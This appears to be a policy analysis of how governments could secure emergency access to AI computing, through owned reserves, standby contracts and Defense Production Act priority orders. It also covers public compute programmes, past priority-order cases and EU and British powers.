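A government can replace an owned reserve all at once or a third each year. Yearly replacement spreads the cost and keeps some of the machines recent, but it also leaves a mixture of chips, which is the problem SpaceX reportedly had at Colossus 1. If the government replaces whole clusters in turn, each job still runs on one kind of chip. With a rental or standby contract, the government can ask for the right to move to newer chips, and it should expect to pay for that right.

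A building may be worth holding in reserve even without chips, much as Anthropic reserves buildings before it orders most of its accelerators. If the intelligence agencies had held an empty, secure building with power and liquid cooling, they could have used any racks that Amazon or Nvidia was able to divert to them in 2026. An empty building wouldn't help in a two-week crisis.

A two-day drill that took back all 50,000 H200s would cost $8–11 million in lost rent, just over 1% of the yearly net cost of lending them out. A useful drill would include loading a current model, moving real data and having the emergency team finish a job. Checking only that the machines switch on wouldn't reveal a missing software licence or an expired security clearance. Another advantage of lending the machines out is that paying customers find broken hardware quickly.

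### Who may declare an emergency?

Without a strict test for access, ordinary work would soon fill the reserve. If the government had owned a reserve of Grace Blackwell chips in 2026, the intelligence agencies would have had a strong case for using it, although their shortage came from late budgeting rather than a sudden emergency. They might have kept the chips for more than six months, leaving none to respond to a major cyberattack during that time.

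The participants in the 2024 exercise couldn't agree on a threshold for using the reserve. They noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has more than a dozen emergencies open at any time, and thought the reserve shouldn't be used for all of them. But they also thought it should cover some emergencies smaller than COVID-19, including some regional ones.

A workable test would be whether extra compute could change the outcome in the time available, and whether the agency has no other way to get it. A flood forecast that needs 200 GPUs for a day would usually fail the second part, because a cloud company can probably supply them. The official who approves a request should also set an end date. Participants in the exercise wanted users to know from the start that support would be temporary, and favoured winding it down gradually.

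Activating the reserve in stages, as with the air fleet, would limit the harm to other users. The government could first recall the machines it had lent at a discount, then displace companies' research, and only in the worst cases interrupt services that the public relies on. The separate approving body that the council proposed in 2021 is a good safeguard against misuse, provided it can meet within hours. If it can't, the programme office could be allowed to recall a small share of the machines for three days while it waits for a decision.

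### Could existing public compute serve?

Many governments already pay for AI computing. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) surveyed programmes in several countries and found that most mainly serve researchers. Some governments own supercomputers, while others give users vouchers or subsidies to rent from private companies. Only ownership gives a government machines it can reassign in an emergency. A voucher does not guarantee access to a machine if every supplier is full.

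The sizes below come from announcements made in 2025 unless the table gives another date, and some programmes have probably grown since.

| Programme | Size | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|
| US national laboratories | About 44,500 accelerators in El Capitan, the largest machine; 100,000 GPUs planned for Solstice | The Energy Department can reassign time on its own machines |
| US National AI Research Resource | No fixed pool; more than 25 private partners in September 2026 | No rule in the announcement of its operations centre |
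| Britain's AI Research Resource | About 5,400 accelerators in Isambard-AI and 1,000 in Dawn | No published rule is apparent |
| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme | About 24,000 accelerators in JUPITER, its largest machine | The EU can request direct access for emergencies, crisis management and security |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five planned, with about 100,000 accelerators each | Not yet settled |
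| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs, supplied by private companies | No published rule is apparent |

El Capitan comes closest to the reserve in the example. It has about 90% as many accelerators, with similar rated speed, and is already used for secret work. But its purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, and it uses AMD chips, so a team whose software runs only on Nvidia hardware would have to adapt that software first. Solstice, which the Energy Department is building with Nvidia and Oracle, would be large enough for almost any emergency proposed so far. It was due to open in 2026, and its partners could still agree on rules for emergency use.

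The National AI Research Resource connects US researchers with computing from federal agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation says the resource has supported more than 800 projects since 2024. It began as a pilot due to expire in January 2026, and the foundation is now making it permanent, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

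The new operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource will receive $35 million over five years (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The money is not for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could be spent on compute, a year's share would rent 50,000 H200s for about 28 hours. The centre could still be useful in a crisis, because it will run a portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. The programme office in the 2021 blueprint had much the same jobs, so adding an emergency role to the centre would probably cost less than creating a new organisation.

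The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC gives Europe the clearest legal basis for emergency use. But JUPITER has less than half the rated speed of the laboratory's original order for 24,000 GB200s, and researchers are already using it. The gigafactories would be large enough, but private investors are supposed to pay for much of them and will want customers, so the EU should settle its emergency rights before the investors sign. Britain's machines are too small for the largest jobs, though 5,400 accelerators would have been enough for the peak that SCSP reported in the Iran war. India would have to rely on what its contracts with private suppliers allow.

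The US Air Force has a similar opportunity at five bases where it has offered sites for AI data centres. Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the data centres will mainly serve commercial users. The government gets no right to the machines just because they are on a military base. But the Air Force could ask for a standby right while negotiating the lease, when the developer still needs the land and has no tenants to displace.

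## Can a government require suppliers to serve it first?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the US government require a company to fill government orders before commercial ones. The laboratory could probably have used it to go to the front of the queue for its 24,000 accelerators, but it would still have had to find a building and pay the ordinary price. Most other governments have weaker powers over the key suppliers, so they have to bargain.

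### Is the Act in force?

On 9 December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December, a date extended from 30 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Congress changed the date in the U.S. Code through a stopgap funding law, which the president signed on 2 September.

Two bills before Congress that week could include another extension of the Defense Production Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), drafted on 8 December, would continue government funding until 19 March 2027. The same day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The previous year's defence bill extended the Act from January to September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

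Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A few provisions never expire, including the one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order. The Selective Service Act of 1948 also gives the armed forces an older priority power, but it covers only articles and materials for their own use.

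### How a rated order works

A rated order is an order that a company must fill ahead of its ordinary ones. The Commerce Department writes the rules for most industrial goods and services, and it has authorised the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to place rated orders. Other agencies can ask Commerce for help. A rated order must support an approved national defence programme, but the law defines national defence to include energy supply, disaster response and the protection of critical infrastructure.

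If the laboratory belonged to the Energy Department, an official would first confirm that its work fell under an approved programme. The order would then need a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), a signature and a standard statement to the supplier that the rules apply.

| Rating | Goes ahead of | Normal deadline for the supplier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days |
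| DX, for the highest national priorities | DO-rated and unrated orders | 10 working days |

Officials can set a much shorter deadline for emergency orders, with a minimum of six hours if a disaster has already struck and 12 hours if one is imminent.

A supplier must normally accept a rated order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must refuse and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also refuse an order that would delay one it has already accepted with the same or a higher rating. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the product. It can't charge the government more than it charges other customers. A company that deliberately breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison.

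A supplier has to delay commercial orders only as much as it must to meet the priority order's delivery date. Suppose a server maker finishes racks holding 10,000 accelerators each month and has promised them all to commercial customers. If the laboratory needs 24,000 accelerators within three months, those customers receive 6,000 in that time instead of 30,000, and their remaining orders arrive up to 2.4 months late. If the laboratory can wait six months, the customers receive 36,000 of the 60,000 made in that time. The supplier decides which commercial customers wait.

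A company filling a rated order must pass the rating on to its own US suppliers. A server maker, for example, would place rated orders for chips, cables and cooling parts, and each of those suppliers would have to put the rated orders first too.

A displaced customer can't normally recover its losses from the supplier, because the Act protects companies from damages that result from obeying it. Eastern Air Lines, for example, won about $24.5 million from McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late while the manufacturer put military orders for the Vietnam War first, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976. The Act doesn't require the government to compensate the customer either.

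### Does the power reach rented compute?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) plainly covers accelerators, and it probably covers rented capacity too. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes the president's power as covering contracts for "materials and services", and renting out a working cluster is a service. But no court appears to have ruled on a rated order for cloud capacity, and a supplier would have several arguments against such an order.

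A supplier could first argue that an agency's order doesn't meet the supplier's usual terms. Many neoclouds sell only contracts of several years, often with a large prepayment, so they could make this argument if an agency wanted a cluster for three months. The agency would have a stronger case against CoreWeave, which already sells contracts of three to six months.

A company can also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that product in the past two years. This could protect an AI developer whose machines run only its own models, but not Google or SpaceX, which both rent accelerators to outsiders.

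Most of the useful machines are already rented. If the government wanted a cluster that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, it would send the order to SpaceX, which would have to take the machines back from Anthropic. The rules were written mainly for goods that have not yet been made, so it is unclear whether they allow a supplier to interrupt a service it is already providing. A standby contract would settle that question before an emergency.

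The Act includes a separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials could use it to make suppliers set aside capacity for expected rated orders, which would create something close to a compute reserve. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

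### What a priority order cannot do

The government has no authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory makers' factories in South Korea. That matters less for a modest order, because Nvidia is an American company and can be required to give the government chips it was about to ship to somebody else. JPMorgan's forecast of 23.3 million AI chips for 2027 implies that the industry will ship 24,000 about every nine hours. An order for 5 million accelerators would be harder to fill, because the government would need the foreign factories to produce more.

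Getting chips sooner also wouldn't help a laboratory that has no building to put them in. If a rated order got its transformers delivered by the end of construction, the 35-month wait calculated earlier would fall only to 32 months. Even that reduction might be difficult to achieve, because the United States imports most of its large transformers.

A higher rating also wouldn't have given US intelligence agencies the secure buildings they lacked for classified work in 2026. It can't give a technician a security clearance or turn a shared commercial network into a classified one.

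The order doesn't include funding either, so Congress would first have to provide the roughly $500 million needed for three months of the laboratory's compute.

### Medical supplies in 2020 and 2021

In April 2020, during the pandemic, the US Department of Health and Human Services used the priority power to place a rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, for $489 million. General Motors had never made ventilators, so it worked with a small manufacturer, Ventec, and converted a plant in Indiana. It completed the order around the end of August, as the contract required.

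The rating helped General Motors get parts, but the company also had a spare factory, a partner with a working design and a large contract that paid for the conversion. By the time it finished, hospitals needed far fewer ventilators than officials had feared. The department cancelled the last 30,700 of the 43,000 ventilators it had ordered from Philips.

The Act gives the government only limited influence over factories abroad. In April 2020, 3M agreed to bring 166.5 million masks to the United States over three months, mainly from its factories in China. The government could press 3M because it was an American company that owned those factories, but China still had to let the masks leave. Nvidia doesn't own TSMC, which makes its accelerators, so Washington would have less influence over their production.

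The government had also asked 3M to stop sending American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that hospitals there depended on its masks and that other countries might retaliate. The April agreement let those exports continue.

The clearest case of a displaced customer comes from COVID-19 vaccine production. In December 2020, rated orders for the vaccines took up capacity at Catalent, a contract drug manufacturer that also made Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease, for a firm called Horizon. Horizon ran short, and patients with this serious disease had to wait. Quarterly sales of the drug fell from about $344 million to about $2 million before supply resumed in the spring.

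Vaccine makers outside the programme complained that US priority orders were making filters and other supplies hard to get. In June 2021 the government removed the priority ratings from three vaccines not yet authorised in the United States, which left suppliers freer to serve other customers.

Putting vaccines first was probably right, since thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day. But officials seem to have learned about some of the work that vaccine orders displaced only when other patients or manufacturers complained. A government planning to take over a cluster would do better to ask beforehand what runs on it.

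### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about access to a model. The military already had Claude and wanted different terms of use, so more accelerators would not have resolved it. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't supply a version of Claude without its usage limits and could therefore refuse an order for one. The government could have replied that the software was the same and only the contract differed. No court had to decide, because the Pentagon never placed the order.

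There is no public record of the government using a rated order to take compute away from an AI company. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act only to collect information about compute, by making companies report very large AI clusters and training runs. President Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. A similar survey would help officials find a suitable cluster in an emergency, since ownership and use are hard to trace from outside.

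### Access in return for permits, land or power

A government can also bargain for priority while a developer still needs something from it. In early 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The federal government would speed up permits, offer suitable land and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments.

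IFP proposes making security a condition of faster construction because it thinks competition discourages companies from paying for enough security themselves. A developer that spends heavily on protection may fall behind one that doesn't. The condition would make that spending a sensible business decision.

The government could add surge access as a condition on the same principle. One percent of a 5-gigawatt cluster is 50 megawatts, as much as the laboratory wanted. At a rent of $10 million per megawatt-year, the owner would lose $125 million by giving up that much for three months without payment. Opening the whole cluster one month earlier would bring in more than $4 billion of rent. The owner should therefore accept the condition if the government can save it a month, and its loss would be smaller if the government paid for what it used.

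The agreement would need to state how much notice the government must give, how long it may use the site and what kind of work the site must support. Every tenant's contract would need the same terms. The government can more easily attach such conditions to a lease of federal land or a subsidised loan, which it is free to refuse, than to a permit that a developer is legally entitled to.

This approach can't help with an emergency in 2027, because it covers only data centres that companies have yet to build. The government also has to deliver what it promises in return. A developer that expects its permit on time anyway, or that can get cheap power in the Gulf, has little reason to accept extra obligations. IFP itself worries about companies moving abroad.

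### Putting US buyers ahead of exports

The GAIN AI Act would use export controls to favour US buyers. Before selling advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have to certify that it had offered them to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December.

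The GAIN AI Act appears not to have become law since. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the chip measures in the December 2026 bill, and the GAIN AI Act isn't among the three it names. The Commerce Department had already adopted a milder version in January 2026, when it began requiring companies seeking licences to sell certain Nvidia chips to China to show that the sales wouldn't leave US customers short.

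Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and said it never deprived American customers to serve others. Microsoft and Amazon, which would have been first in line for the chips, supported it. The Act would do little for a government that needs chips quickly, because it would help American buyers in general, and the hyperscalers have the money and finished buildings to take the chips at once. An agency would still have to compete with them unless it also placed a rated order.

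### What the EU and Britain can do

The EU has two relevant laws, and neither gives it much control over AI compute. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can place binding priority orders during a declared semiconductor crisis. These orders apply to factories that received special status under the law, and to others that accepted the obligation in return for public money. Surge access would add a similar bargain to the compute zones. But no European factory makes the most advanced accelerators, so the Commission could not use these orders to get them.

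The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the European Commission ask companies to prioritise orders for essential goods in an emergency. Companies can decline, but those that agree must then do so. The act excludes semiconductors because the Chips Act covers them. Some member states have stronger powers. France, for example, updated its requisition law in 2023 and can require defence suppliers to give its orders priority. The EU's most practical source of compute is therefore its own supercomputers, which it already has a right to use in an emergency.

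The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property, so they could in principle take control of a data centre in Britain. The emergency must threaten serious damage, existing laws must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and Parliament can reject them sooner.

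Ministers didn't use this power even in the pandemic. They asked manufacturers for ventilators instead, and one group of companies made about 13,400 in 12 weeks. That suggests a government can get a lot from companies without compelling them when it pays for the work and the public supports it. In a compute emergency, though, many of the companies the government needed would be American, and some of their best machines would be in other countries.

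### Countries with no chip makers or large clouds

A country without a large AI industry can do the most to secure compute before an emergency begins. If a foreign company wants to build a data centre there, the government can ask for surge access in return for land or a grid connection. The country's own courts can enforce that agreement, and the machines are within its borders. A contract for machines in the United States is weaker, because a US rated order could displace foreign customers along with everyone else.

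American allies can also seek priority through the Pentagon, which has security-of-supply arrangements with countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A partner's defence ministry can ask the Pentagon to give its orders with US companies a priority rating. The US government can refuse, and is most likely to do so when its own agencies need the same chips. The arrangements are for defence needs, so a health ministry may not qualify.

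Smaller countries could also share a reserve if they expect different emergencies. One machine could help forecast a flood in one country and, a year later, analyse a disease outbreak in another. During a pandemic they would all want it at once, so they would need to agree in advance how to divide its computing time.

### The objections

Taking compute from its users could do more harm than good, as the Tepezza shortage suggests. An AI cluster may support a hospital's software or a bank's fraud checks. A supplier protected from lawsuits also has less reason to resist the order. The government can limit the damage by choosing machines used for research that can pause, and by compensating the people who lose them. Fifty megawatts is only about 3% of the capacity CoreWeave had running in the autumn of 2026. But the laboratory wants its accelerators in one place, so one customer might lose a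 whole cluster while the others lose nothing, which makes compensation more important than the 3% figure suggests.

Investors might also hesitate to finance data centres that the government could commandeer. The risk should be small if the power is rarely used. If the government took 3% of a supplier's capacity for three months once every ten years, customers would lose less than 0.1% of their compute on average, and the supplier would still receive rent. Uncertainty could deter investors more than the average loss, because lenders can't price the risk of a power with no clear limit. A published cap and a rule on compensation would reassure them at little cost.

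Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Recent spending supports his argument. The Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later, Roll Call reported further support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (*Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026).

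These examples involve subsidies, which come from a different part of the Act. Priority orders are mostly routine, and the Pentagon places about 300,000 a year with little controversy. But both powers rest on the same broad idea of national defence, and the threat against Anthropic shows that an administration may consider using the Act to win a dispute with a supplier.

Congress could narrow the power without abolishing it. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would have limited government control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. Even a year is long for compute, because a developer might not recover from losing its main cluster for that time. A limit of 90 days would cover most of the emergencies discussed here. Congress could also bar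 officials from using a rated order to change how a supplier lets customers use its models, which would keep a request for machines from becoming a dispute like the one with Anthropic.
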